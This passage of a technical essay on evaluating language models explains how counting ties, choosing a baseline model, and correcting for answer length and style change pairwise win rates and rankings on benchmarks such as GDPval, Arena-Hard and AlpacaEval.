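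The tie rate can depend on how the models generate their answers as well as on the judge. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that letting models share random numbers can change win rates, and even the ranking of three or more models. Suppose two identical copies of a model are compared on 100 prompts. With separate random numbers, the two copies' answers differ, and one copy might have 45 wins, 10 ties and 45 losses. With shared random numbers, their answers are the same, and a consistent judge calls all 100 comparisons ties. The score stays at 50% if ties count as half a win, but it falls from 45% to 0% if they count as losses and rises from 55% to 100% if they count as wins.

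Counting ties as half a win is the safest default for a baseline win rate because it gives evenly matched models 50% and uses every prompt. The other rules suit narrower questions. A company that will pay to switch models only for better answers might count ties as losses. Counting ties as wins suits a company that wants to replace the baseline with something cheaper and no worse, if the baseline's answers are acceptable. If 40 of P's 60 ties were pairs of useless answers, its 90% win-or-tie rate would include 40 prompts on which neither model helped the user.

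### A published ranking that depends on the rule

*IsoVRBench* shows how much the rule for counting ties can matter. It measures the accuracy of judges rather than win rates. Each of its 8,000 pairs has a known better video, and a scoring model is correct if it gives that video the higher score. Li, He and colleagues report accuracy with ties counted as wrong and with ties dropped. The table also shows accuracy with half credit for ties, calculated from their rounded tie rates.

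| Scoring model | Ties | Ties as wrong | Ties dropped | Ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3 (1st) | 73.6 (1st) | 73.3 |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7 (2nd) | 69.7 (5th) | 69.7 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 2% | 68.4 (3rd) | 69.8 (4th) | 69.4 |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 | 2% | 68.1 (4th) | 69.5 (6th) | 69.1 |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2 (5th) | 70.3 (3rd) | 69.7 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5 (6th) | 67.5 (7th) | 67.0 |
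| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0 (7th) | 71.3 (2nd) | 68.5 |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9 (8th) | 64.8 (8th) | 61.4 |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5 (9th) | 50.7 (9th) | 50.0 |

VisionReward moves from seventh to second when ties are dropped. PickScore stays at 69.7% but falls from second to fifth because three models with more ties overtake it. If each tie earned half credit, VisionReward would come sixth.

The researchers count ties as wrong because a tie fails to rank a pair that people can tell apart. This is reasonable when every pair has a right answer, but a judge that often declares ties can then score below the 50% expected from guessing. LiFT scores 19.5% under this rule, but 50% when ties get half credit. On the shuffled videos, VisionReward scores 27.7% with ties counted as wrong and 47.4% with ties dropped. It apparently cannot detect the shuffling, but it does not systematically prefer the shuffled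 version. The argument for penalising ties is even weaker in a comparison with a baseline, because some pairs of answers are equally good.

### "Wins or ties" in GDPval

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks such as preparing legal documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, set by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The baseline is a professional's work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared that work with a model's, without being told which was which, and could call a tie.

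The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. It lost the other 52.4%, so it lost more often than it won, however many ties there were. The paper calls this approaching parity, but if there are any ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50% on this measure. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would score 60%.

Later scores are much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives these percentages of wins or ties:

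| Model | Wins or ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The table combines wins and ties, and the remaining comparisons are losses. GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless ties made up at least 69.8% of its comparisons, which seems unlikely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the limit is 34.6%, so the same conclusion is less certain. The order of models with similar scores is also uncertain. If GPT-5.5's tie rate was more than 3.8 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, counting each tie as half a win would put GPT-5.4 ahead.

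OpenAI has not continued this series in its more recent launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, with 1,748 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. These ratings rank the models but do not give the share of tasks on which a model matched a professional. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, omit GDPval. The company still uses the test in research, including a December study, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), that relates GDPval gains to business use of its models.

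"Win rate" is also ambiguous in discussions of GDPval. The public leaderboard shows both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties figure, and Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, charts the win rate by default. The original paper treats ties in three ways. Its headline figure counts a tie as a success, its appendix defines the win rate as the share of comparisons in which the model's work was better, and its measure of agreement between graders scores a tie as 0.5.

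The appendix uses its win rate, w, to estimate how much time a professional saves by trying the model once and redoing the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time.

On average, the professional needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review the model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5, which has a win rate of 39.0%, the work is 1.12 times as fast. They don't count ties as wins, so their estimate assumes that the professional also redoes work that graders considered as good as a colleague's. If another 10% of comparisons were ties and the professional accepted those attempts, the figure would be about 1.26. Counting wins or ties is the better rule for this calculation, though the paper notes that it ignores cases where the human's work is also undesirable.

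The line between a tie and a narrow loss is unreliable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They judged it better than the human's in 23% of ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%.

Agreement between human graders averaged 71%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the agreement expected by chance depends on the mix of verdicts. The paper scores each pair of verdicts as 1 minus the difference between them, so a win from one grader and a tie from the other count as half an agreement. Two graders who independently assigned 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses at random would score 52%. For a weak model with 10% wins, 5% ties and 85% losses, they would score 78%. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, which may be partly due to this higher chance agreement.

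### Models with a tie parameter

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, but two extensions give the tie a probability of its own. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one in 1967, and Roger Davidson published the other in 1970. Set the baseline's strength to 0, let s be the candidate's strength, and write r for exp(s). The Rao-Kupper model is

P(win) = r / (r + θ)

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + θr)

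P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(win) × P(loss).

The parameter θ is at least 1, and at 1 there are no ties. The judge perceives the difference in strength with some random error and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than ln θ in either direction. This is the cumulative-link model with three grades and thresholds at −ln θ and +ln θ. Between equally strong competitors, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so a θ of 2 means ties on a third of prompts.

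The Davidson model is

P(win) = r / (r + 1 + ν√r)

P(loss) = 1 / (r + 1 + ν√r)

P(tie) = ν√r / (r + 1 + ν√r).

Here ν measures how common ties are relative to wins and losses, since P(tie) = ν√(P(win) × P(loss)). At equal strength, the probability of a tie is ν/(2 + ν). For any ν, P(win)/P(loss) equals r, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

In both models, a tie is most likely when the two sides are equally strong, but the models give different results when fitted to P's and Q's records. The table gives each candidate's fitted strength, first with one tie parameter for both candidates and then with a separate parameter for each.

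| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, shared θ | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Davidson, shared ν | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rao-Kupper, separate θ | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Davidson, separate ν | 1.10 | 0.45 |

The shared Davidson model gives P and Q the same strength because it counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Each candidate's strength then depends only on its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, so candidates rank in the same order as when a tie counts as half a win. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability of a tie has the product of the chances of winning and losing as a factor, so a tie counts as one whole win and one whole loss. P's record becomes 90 wins and 70 losses and Q's becomes 65 wins and 45 losses, which puts Q ahead.

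With separate parameters, each model can reproduce both records exactly and ranks P first. The Davidson model then gives the same order as dropping ties, because each strength is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, and that ratio is 3 for P and 1.57 for Q.

Adding a tie parameter does not settle how to treat ties, because sharing it across candidates assumes that the judge is equally reluctant to choose a winner for each of them, apart from the effect of strength. A Davidson model with a shared tie parameter predicts 42.5 wins, 35 ties and 22.5 losses for both P and Q, which fits neither. Tie rates can also differ for other reasons, for example because one candidate belongs to the same model family as the baseline and gives similar answers. The parameter also combines the effects of the judge's habits, the difficulty of the prompts and the number of available grades, so an evaluator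 should re-estimate it after changing any of them.

### What to report

A single percentage is not enough to recover the wins, ties and losses, but two suitable ones are. If h is the score with ties counted as half and t is the tie rate, then

wins = h − t/2, and losses = 1 − h − t/2.

For P, these give 60% − 30% = 30% wins and 40% − 30% = 10% losses. Reporting the share of wins and the share of wins or ties works equally well, since the difference is the tie rate. A win rate that excludes ties is not enough, even with the number of decided comparisons, because a reader can't tell whether 40 decided comparisons came from 45 prompts or 400. MPI-SWS, a German computer science institute, runs a model leaderboard that shows this win rate and the number of decided comparisons for each pair of models.

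Reporting the counts of all five grades separately for each order is better still, because readers can then also give large wins extra weight. To reproduce rules that combine the two orders, readers also need the pair of grades for each prompt. These pairs show which ties the judge called and which came from conflicting verdicts. Evaluators who want to distinguish two good answers from two bad ones have to ask the judge to record this, because they can't work it out from the grades later.

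Missing verdicts should be counted separately from ties. The two UnifiedReward models in *IsoVRBench* returned no judgement on 78 pairs, which the benchmark counted as wrong, and GDPval's automated grader excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks. The score depends on whether a missing verdict is treated as a tie, a loss or an excluded prompt, just as it depends on the rule for ties.

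## How the choice of baseline changes the result

A baseline separates two candidates on a prompt when its answer is better than one of theirs and worse than the other. A very strong baseline rarely does this, because it usually beats both. Suppose a prompt asks for code that deletes certain images from a folder. If the baseline's code deletes exactly the right images and each candidate's code has a bug, both candidates lose, even if one bug is trivial and the other erases the whole folder. A very weak baseline also rarely separates candidates, because it usually loses to both. This problem is called saturation. Most candidates receive the same verdict on most prompts, so their win rates cluster near 0% against a very strong baseline and near 100% against a very weak one.

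The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how much sensitivity is lost when the baseline is much weaker or stronger than the candidate. In this model, a small gain in the candidate's strength raises a win rate of p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The same gain therefore raises the win rate about a fifth as much at 95% as at 50%. Random error also shrinks near the ends of the scale, but only in proportion to the square root of p(1 − p), so real differences become harder to detect.

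Saturation can also distort what the ranking measures. If the baseline wins nearly every comparison except on prompts that ask for limericks, the ranking mostly reflects how well the candidates write limericks.

### How informative a baseline is

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure a baseline's ability to separate candidates by its informativeness. They take every combination of one prompt and two models and find the share in which the two models receive different verdicts. With N prompts and M candidates,

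informativeness = combinations with different verdicts / (N × M(M − 1)/2).

The next table gives invented grades for four candidates on three prompts. Four candidates form six pairs, so there are 18 combinations.

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs that differ by win or loss | Pairs that differ by grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
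| Prompt 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 5 |

If the evaluator keeps only wins and losses, 7 of the 18 combinations differ, an informativeness of 39%. With all five grades, 15 differ, or 83%, although the winners and losers are the same.

Win-or-lose verdicts can separate at most about half of the pairs of candidates on a prompt. If k of the M candidates beat the baseline, the verdicts separate only the k(M − k) pairs made up of a winner and a loser. With 21 candidates, the maximum is 10 × 11 = 110 of the 210 pairs, or 52%. If the judge's preferences are transitive and rank all the answers to a prompt in a single order, k is the number of answers above the baseline's, so a baseline reaches the maximum only when its answer ranks in the middle on every prompt. Grades can separate more pairs than this, as they do in the table.

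A baseline whose average quality is in the middle of the candidates' range may still be uninformative. Suppose it always writes better code than every candidate but worse poems than any of them. On a test that is half code and half poetry, every candidate loses on all the code prompts and wins on all the poetry prompts. They all score 50%, and their wins and losses don't distinguish any two of them.

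Informativeness counts random differences along with real ones, so a high value is not always a good sign. A judge that picks uniformly at random from five grades would still separate about 80% of pairs. The measure is therefore better for comparing baselines under one judge than for comparing judges.

### Each of 22 models as the baseline

To test how much the baseline matters, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The judges were five open models (DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two sizes of Qwen3). Each judge ran the full round robin, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each baseline, the researchers ranked the models by collapsed win rate and compared that ranking with the one from the same judge's round robin and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025.

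The measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. If no models tie, the share of pairs in the opposite order is (1 − correlation)/2. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so a correlation of 0.818 with the round-robin ranking means that 21 pairs are reversed.

The paper's full lists of baselines for each judge often differ from its summary table of the best and worst results. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, for example, the lowest correlation with the round robin is 0.662 in the full list and 0.766 in the summary. The figures here come from the full lists unless the text names the summary. The table here shows eight of the baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

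| Baseline | Informativeness | Correlation with round robin | Pairs reversed | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 45.5% | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.7% | 0.870 | 15 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3 235B | 57.6% | 0.844 | 18 | 0.571 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0% | 0.905 | 11 | 0.581 |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | 61.0% | 0.913 | 10 | 0.495 |
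| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that baselines from the middle of the ranking gave results that correlated best with the round robin, while those from the top and bottom did worst. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, had the lowest correlation with both reference rankings under all five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness explained 59% of the variation in how well baselines reproduced the round robin.

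DeepSeek-V3 preferred o3 to every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that two thirds of the evaluation budget was wasted. The informativeness of o3 is still 45% because that figure counts all five grades. The other 250 prompts can account for at most 33 percentage points, so at least 12 must come from prompts that o3 won, where the candidates differed mainly in how badly they lost. The experiment's rankings used collapsed verdicts, which discard this information. A linear score might have retained some of it, but the paper doesn't test one.

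The researchers also increased the number of prompts from 50 to 750. At around 600 prompts, the average baseline agreed with the human ranking about as well as the round robin did, but the correlation with o3 as the baseline stayed far lower throughout.

The worst baselines were less consistent across judges. Llama 4 Maverick was the second-worst baseline with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, but better than average with both sizes of GPT-OSS. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 older models, the worst baseline was a weak model, Falcon 40B. Its correlation with the round robin was only 0.600, compared with 0.964 for the two best baselines, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the one AlpacaEval uses as its official baseline, was second to last at 0.782.

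A small part of the error may come from how the researchers scored the baseline. They gave it one minus the candidates' average win rate instead of 50%. If the candidates averaged 60%, the baseline would score 40% and rank below a candidate that beat it on only 45% of prompts.

The baseline that best reproduces the judge's round robin may not be the one that best reproduces human preferences. With all five judges, Qwen3 235B was worse than average at reproducing the round robin but better than average at reproducing human preferences. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, six of the 22 baselines agreed with people better than the full round robin, which had a correlation of 0.495 in the summary table. Some of those six may have done well by luck, so an evaluator shouldn't choose a baseline just because it ranked first in this comparison.

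### Baseline or judge

The next table gives the highest and lowest correlations that each judge produced across the 22 baselines.

| Judge | Round robin, best | Round robin, worst | Human ranking, best | Human ranking, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
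| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

Moving from the best baseline to the worst lowers the correlation with the human ranking by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge (0.18 to 0.31 in the summary table). When each judge ran a full round robin, the correlation ranged from 0.333 for Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B, a difference of 0.18. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more.

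The claim that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge is well supported, but the claim that it often matters more depends on comparing extremes. The best and worst of 22 baselines will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges, even if the typical effect is the same. Without o3, the strongest model, the gap in correlation between the best and worst baselines falls to between 0.13 and 0.20. The standard deviation of the correlations is 0.04 to 0.07 across baselines and about 0.07 across judges. Avoiding o3 as a baseline therefore removes much of the risk, and choosing a good judge still matters at least as much as choosing among the remaining baselines.

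A model's score can change much more with a new baseline than with a new judge. Yorke kept o3-mini as the baseline and replaced GPT-4.1 as judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score moved by only 0.18 points, although the result changed between win, tie and loss on 38.3% of prompts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge instead lowered the score by 3.97 points. Changing the baseline can move every score by tens of points, because the candidates face a different opponent. Such a shift doesn't indicate a problem, so an evaluator has to look at the order of the models to see whether the new baseline is better or worse.

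### Choosing a middling baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against baselines from either end of the ranking, but where a baseline ranks depends on which models are being tested. A baseline in the middle of all 22 models may lose to each of the top five on most prompts. To rank those five, an evaluator needs a baseline closer to their level.

The official baseline for Arena-Hard v2.0's hard prompts, o3 Mini, was a good choice for this group because it had the highest informativeness of the 22 models with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. But even with o3 Mini, two candidates received the same grade in 39% of combinations. A better baseline can reduce these ties but not eliminate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against ranking models through a baseline when direct comparisons are affordable.

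Existing leaderboards or a small pilot can help an evaluator who doesn't know which models are in the middle of the ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew ten prompts and between 3 and 22 models at random, calculated how informative each model was as a baseline, and compared the results with those from the full data. They repeated this 30 times. The correlation between the pilot and full-data results was above 0.86 with at least three models and above 0.91 with at least eight. The pilots also consistently placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative baselines.

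Comparing three models with 22 possible baselines on ten prompts takes at most 660 judgements, whereas a full evaluation with one baseline takes 15,750. But three models form only three pairs, so the pilot estimates each baseline's value from 30 combinations. Even if these are independent, the standard error is about nine percentage points, which is large given that the full-data values ranged only from 45% to 61%. If the reported correlations describe averages over the 30 repetitions, a single pilot would do worse. The pilot is therefore more useful for rejecting an extreme baseline than for choosing between two reasonable ones.

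The researchers also recommend publishing the baseline's informativeness alongside the ranking. To interpret that figure, readers need to know which models and judge were used to calculate it, because adding ten weak models to a leaderboard could change the figure even if the baseline stayed the same.

### Several baselines

WildBench averages a candidate's rewards over three baselines, so the result depends less on any one of them. Lin and colleagues' results show that each baseline separates some models better than others. The table gives two gaps in reward, on a scale from −100 to +100. The first is between GPT-4o, the best model in the test, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which came 13th. The second is between two weak models, Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2B.

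| Baseline | GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 2 70B's lead over Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.1 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 25.4 | 60.8 |

The gap between strong models is widest against the strongest baseline, and the gap between weak models is widest against the weakest. Averaging the results from all three baselines covers the whole range of model strength, which suits a leaderboard whose models differ this much.

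The order of two similar models can also depend on the baseline. Llama 3 70B has a higher reward than Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4 Turbo (−19.0 vs. −20.4) and Llama 2 70B (50.2 vs. 46.3), but a lower one against Claude 3 Haiku (31.9 vs. 34.3). Averaging the three rewards gives a single order, but not necessarily the one people prefer. Here the average puts Llama 3 70B ahead by 0.9 points, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters preferred Claude 3 Opus.

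Using three baselines instead of one has a small measured benefit. Lin and colleagues compared their rankings of 14 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, without correcting for length. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.982 when Claude 3 Haiku (the middle baseline) was used alone, 0.978 when all three baselines were averaged, and 0.965 when either of the other two was used alone. With 14 models, swapping one pair of neighbours can account for the difference between 0.982 and 0.978, so the middle baseline did as well as the average with a third of the comparisons. Averaging is still useful for evaluators who don't know in advance which baseline will be in the middle.

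Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested combinations of baselines, adding models in random order until all 22 were in use. As they added baselines, agreement with the round robin rose and varied less between orders. But a single baseline chosen at random had an average correlation with the round robin of about 0.92 in this test, compared with 0.82 for o3, so avoiding o3 helped more than adding baselines to a random first choice.

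If the budget is fixed, each extra baseline means fewer prompts. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, held the number of judgements constant and varied how many comparisons they made on each prompt. Agreement with Chatbot Arena fell as they used fewer prompts with more comparisons on each. This is only indirect evidence, because they compared randomly chosen pairs of models instead of using fixed baselines, but it supports spending the budget on prompts first.

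The same study suggests that one reasonable baseline can be enough. With GPT-4o judging answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, a ranking of 18 models based on comparing each with the March 2023 GPT-4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.953 with Chatbot Arena, while a full round robin had 0.944. With the weaker judge Llama 3.1 70B, the baseline ranking did somewhat worse than the round robin, at 0.899 compared with 0.934.

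### Replacing an old baseline

A middling baseline becomes weak as better models appear. AlpacaEval began with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its baseline, and GPT-4 soon beat it on 95.3% of prompts, which left later models less than five points of room to improve. In January 2024, the benchmark's developers changed the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder and to reflect the state of the art at the time.

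The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 22.1% against the new baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. If the Bradley-Terry model held and nothing else had changed, the odds from the two comparisons could be multiplied. Odds of 20.3 to 1 for GPT-4 over text-davinci-003 and 3.5 to 1 for GPT-4 Turbo over GPT-4 give about 71 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo would have scored 98.6% against the old baseline. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo would then be about three points with the old baseline and 28 with the new one. This calculation is only an illustration, because AlpacaEval also changed its judge at the same time and began recording probabilities instead of choices.

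Arena-Hard-Auto also replaced its baseline, the March 2023 GPT-4. By November 2024, two models on its leaderboard had win rates above 90% against that baseline, and version 2.0 switched to o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The open model Athene-V2-Chat scored 72.1% on the old version of the benchmark. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists it at 14.3% on the new version's hard prompts and 24.2% on creative writing. All three scores are corrected for style. The model had not become worse, so a chart that joined the old and new scores with a line would be misleading. The new version used stronger baselines, but it also changed the prompts and the judge, and these scores can't show how much of the fall each change caused.

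The newer baseline is also becoming less useful for comparing strong models. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 super 120b a12b*, a page describing one of the company's open models, reports Arena-Hard v2.0 scores of 73.9, 75.2 and 90.3 for the three models it compares. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small improvement in a model that scores 90% raises its score only about a third as much as the same improvement would at 50%.

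After a baseline is replaced, the best way to keep scores comparable over time is to score the old models again against the new baseline. If the evaluator has kept their answers, only the judging has to be repeated, which costs $20 per model at Arena-Hard-Auto's original price. Publishing scores against both baselines, with the same prompts and judge, would show how the replacement changed the models' order and the gaps between them. Changing the judge or the prompts in a separate step would keep their effects distinct from the baseline's.

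It is cheaper to estimate the new scores with a statistical model. AlpacaEval's regression for correcting answer length can also predict a model's win rate against a different baseline. These predictions are least reliable when a candidate beats the old baseline almost every time, which is also when a new baseline is most needed. On 500 prompts, a candidate with 10 losses to the old baseline has odds of 49 to 1, and one with 5 losses has odds of 99 to 1. Five losses could easily become wins on a second run, which would roughly double the candidate's estimated odds against any new baseline.

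### When the baseline is the model of interest

Saturation is a problem for ranking candidates against one another, but it matters much less for testing whether a new model beats a particular old one. If a team wants to know whether a change to its training method helped, the right opponent is the model trained with the existing method, however strong or weak it is. A win rate of 90% against that model answers the question directly and doesn't depend on transitivity. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call such a baseline a natural anchor. The human professionals' work in GDPval is another example, if the reader wants to compare a model with the professionals and not with other models.

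A new method should be the baseline when it is being compared with several existing ones. If a team has a new method, N, and three older ones, A, B and C, using N as the baseline tests it directly against each older method in three sets of comparisons. Using A as the baseline also takes three sets, but only one of them includes N, so N's standing relative to B and C must be inferred indirectly. In either design, the evaluator should report results only for the pairs that the judge compared.

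A team that wants to rank all its models may not need a baseline. With three models, comparing every pair takes three judgements per prompt, the same as comparing each model with an outside baseline. With four models, it takes six judgements instead of four. For larger groups, the team can often identify the few pairs that matter, such as a method and a version of it that uses fewer resources, and compare only those.

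## Correcting win rates for length and style

A baseline also sets a standard for length, although nobody chose it for its length. If the judge prefers longer answers, a candidate gains by writing more than the baseline and loses by writing less.

### The baseline's length as a hidden standard

The baseline's answer length differs between benchmarks. AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, writes answers that average 2,049 characters. Claude 3 Opus averages 1,388 and the March 2023 GPT-4 averages 1,371, so a judge that favors long answers puts both at a disadvantage. On Arena-Hard v0.1, the March 2023 GPT-4 is itself the baseline, and its answers average 423 tokens. Of the 71 other models on Arena-Hard-Auto's November 2024 leaderboard, 55 write longer answers than the baseline, including every model that beats it. This doesn't prove that the judge is biased, since newer models may be both better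 and wordier.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of length in 2024 by changing only the instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they asked it to explain things in as much detail as possible, its average answer grew from 328 to 421 tokens, almost exactly the baseline's length. Its win rate rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Claude 3 Opus. Asking it to be chatty added 33 to 47 tokens but raised the win rate by less than one point. Length alone therefore does not explain the gains, and Li and colleagues note that the detailed answers may have been more helpful. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since in the later Arena-Hard paper the same request for detail added only 2.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

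### Predicting the result at equal length

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how the candidate would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With a fixed baseline, it has the form

log-odds that the candidate wins = θ + φ × tanh((L − L₀)/σ) + ψγ.

The first term, θ, is the candidate's general advantage over the baseline. In the second term, L and L₀ are the lengths of the candidate's and baseline's answers, σ is the standard deviation of L − L₀, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less as the gap grows. In the third term, γ is the prompt's difficulty for the baseline and ψ is the candidate's sensitivity to that difficulty.

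The software first estimates γ for every prompt from all the models' results. It then fits θ, φ and ψ to each candidate separately, so adding a model doesn't change existing scores. Finally, it sets the length term to zero, predicts the candidate's chance of winning on each prompt, and averages the predictions. If θ and ψ are 0 and φ is 1, a candidate whose answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 68% of the time, and one whose answers are two standard deviations longer wins 72%. Both have a corrected win rate of 50%.

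Dubois and colleagues checked the method by asking models to be concise or detailed. The table gives the models' win rates in percent, before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise | Default | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
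| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

The correction removes most of the effect of these instructions. When instructed to answer in detail, Claude 2.1 led the default GPT-4 by 8.6 points before the correction. After the correction the two were level, although the default Claude 2.1 was five points behind GPT-4. The correction also moved the June 2023 GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard.

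Evidence is mixed on whether the correction improves agreement with human voters. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found that it raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, an increase with a p-value of 0.07. In a comparison of 14 models by Lin and colleagues, the correction lowered the correlation from 0.960 to 0.924. The benefit seems to depend on the models and prompts, and 14 models are too few to settle the question.

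*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can estimate the effect of length accurately only if every model writes some long answers and some short ones, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. Suppose a candidate's answers are all so much longer than the baseline's that the tanh term is always close to 1. The data then determine only the sum θ + φ, not how much of it comes from quality (θ) and how much from length (φ). AlpacaEval adds a small penalty on large values of φ, so it would attribute most of the advantage to quality and leave the score nearly uncorrected.

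### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

Style control, which Chatbot Arena introduced in August 2024, corrects for formatting as well as length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here a and b are the models' strengths. The four z values are differences in length and in the use of headers, bold text and lists, and each γ is the effect of one difference on the verdict. Before rescaling, each difference is

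(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B).

This makes the differences proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula treats both gaps as 20 tokens.

Arena-Hard-Auto applies the same method to its judge's verdicts, measuring formatting per token. It fits all models together with one set of style effects, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each candidate. A candidate that always writes long answers can therefore still receive a correction, based on how length affected other models. This assumes that length and formatting help every model equally.

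Correcting for length and style changes the top of the Arena-Hard-Auto leaderboard. OpenAI's o1-mini, whose answers average 1,399 tokens, falls from 92.0% and first place to 79.3% and fourth. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from 85.2% to 86.4% and takes first place. Its answers average 691 tokens, compared with 423 for the baseline, so its gain probably comes from its formatting.

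Li and colleagues tested whether instructions about style could still raise a score. The table gives each model's win rate before and after style control.

| Instruction | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.1 → 33.2 | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 |
| As much detail as possible | 25.6 → 28.9 | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 |
| As much markdown as possible | 22.0 → 27.9 | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 |
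| No markdown | 18.0 → 30.4 | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| Chatty | 17.1 → 27.3 | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 |

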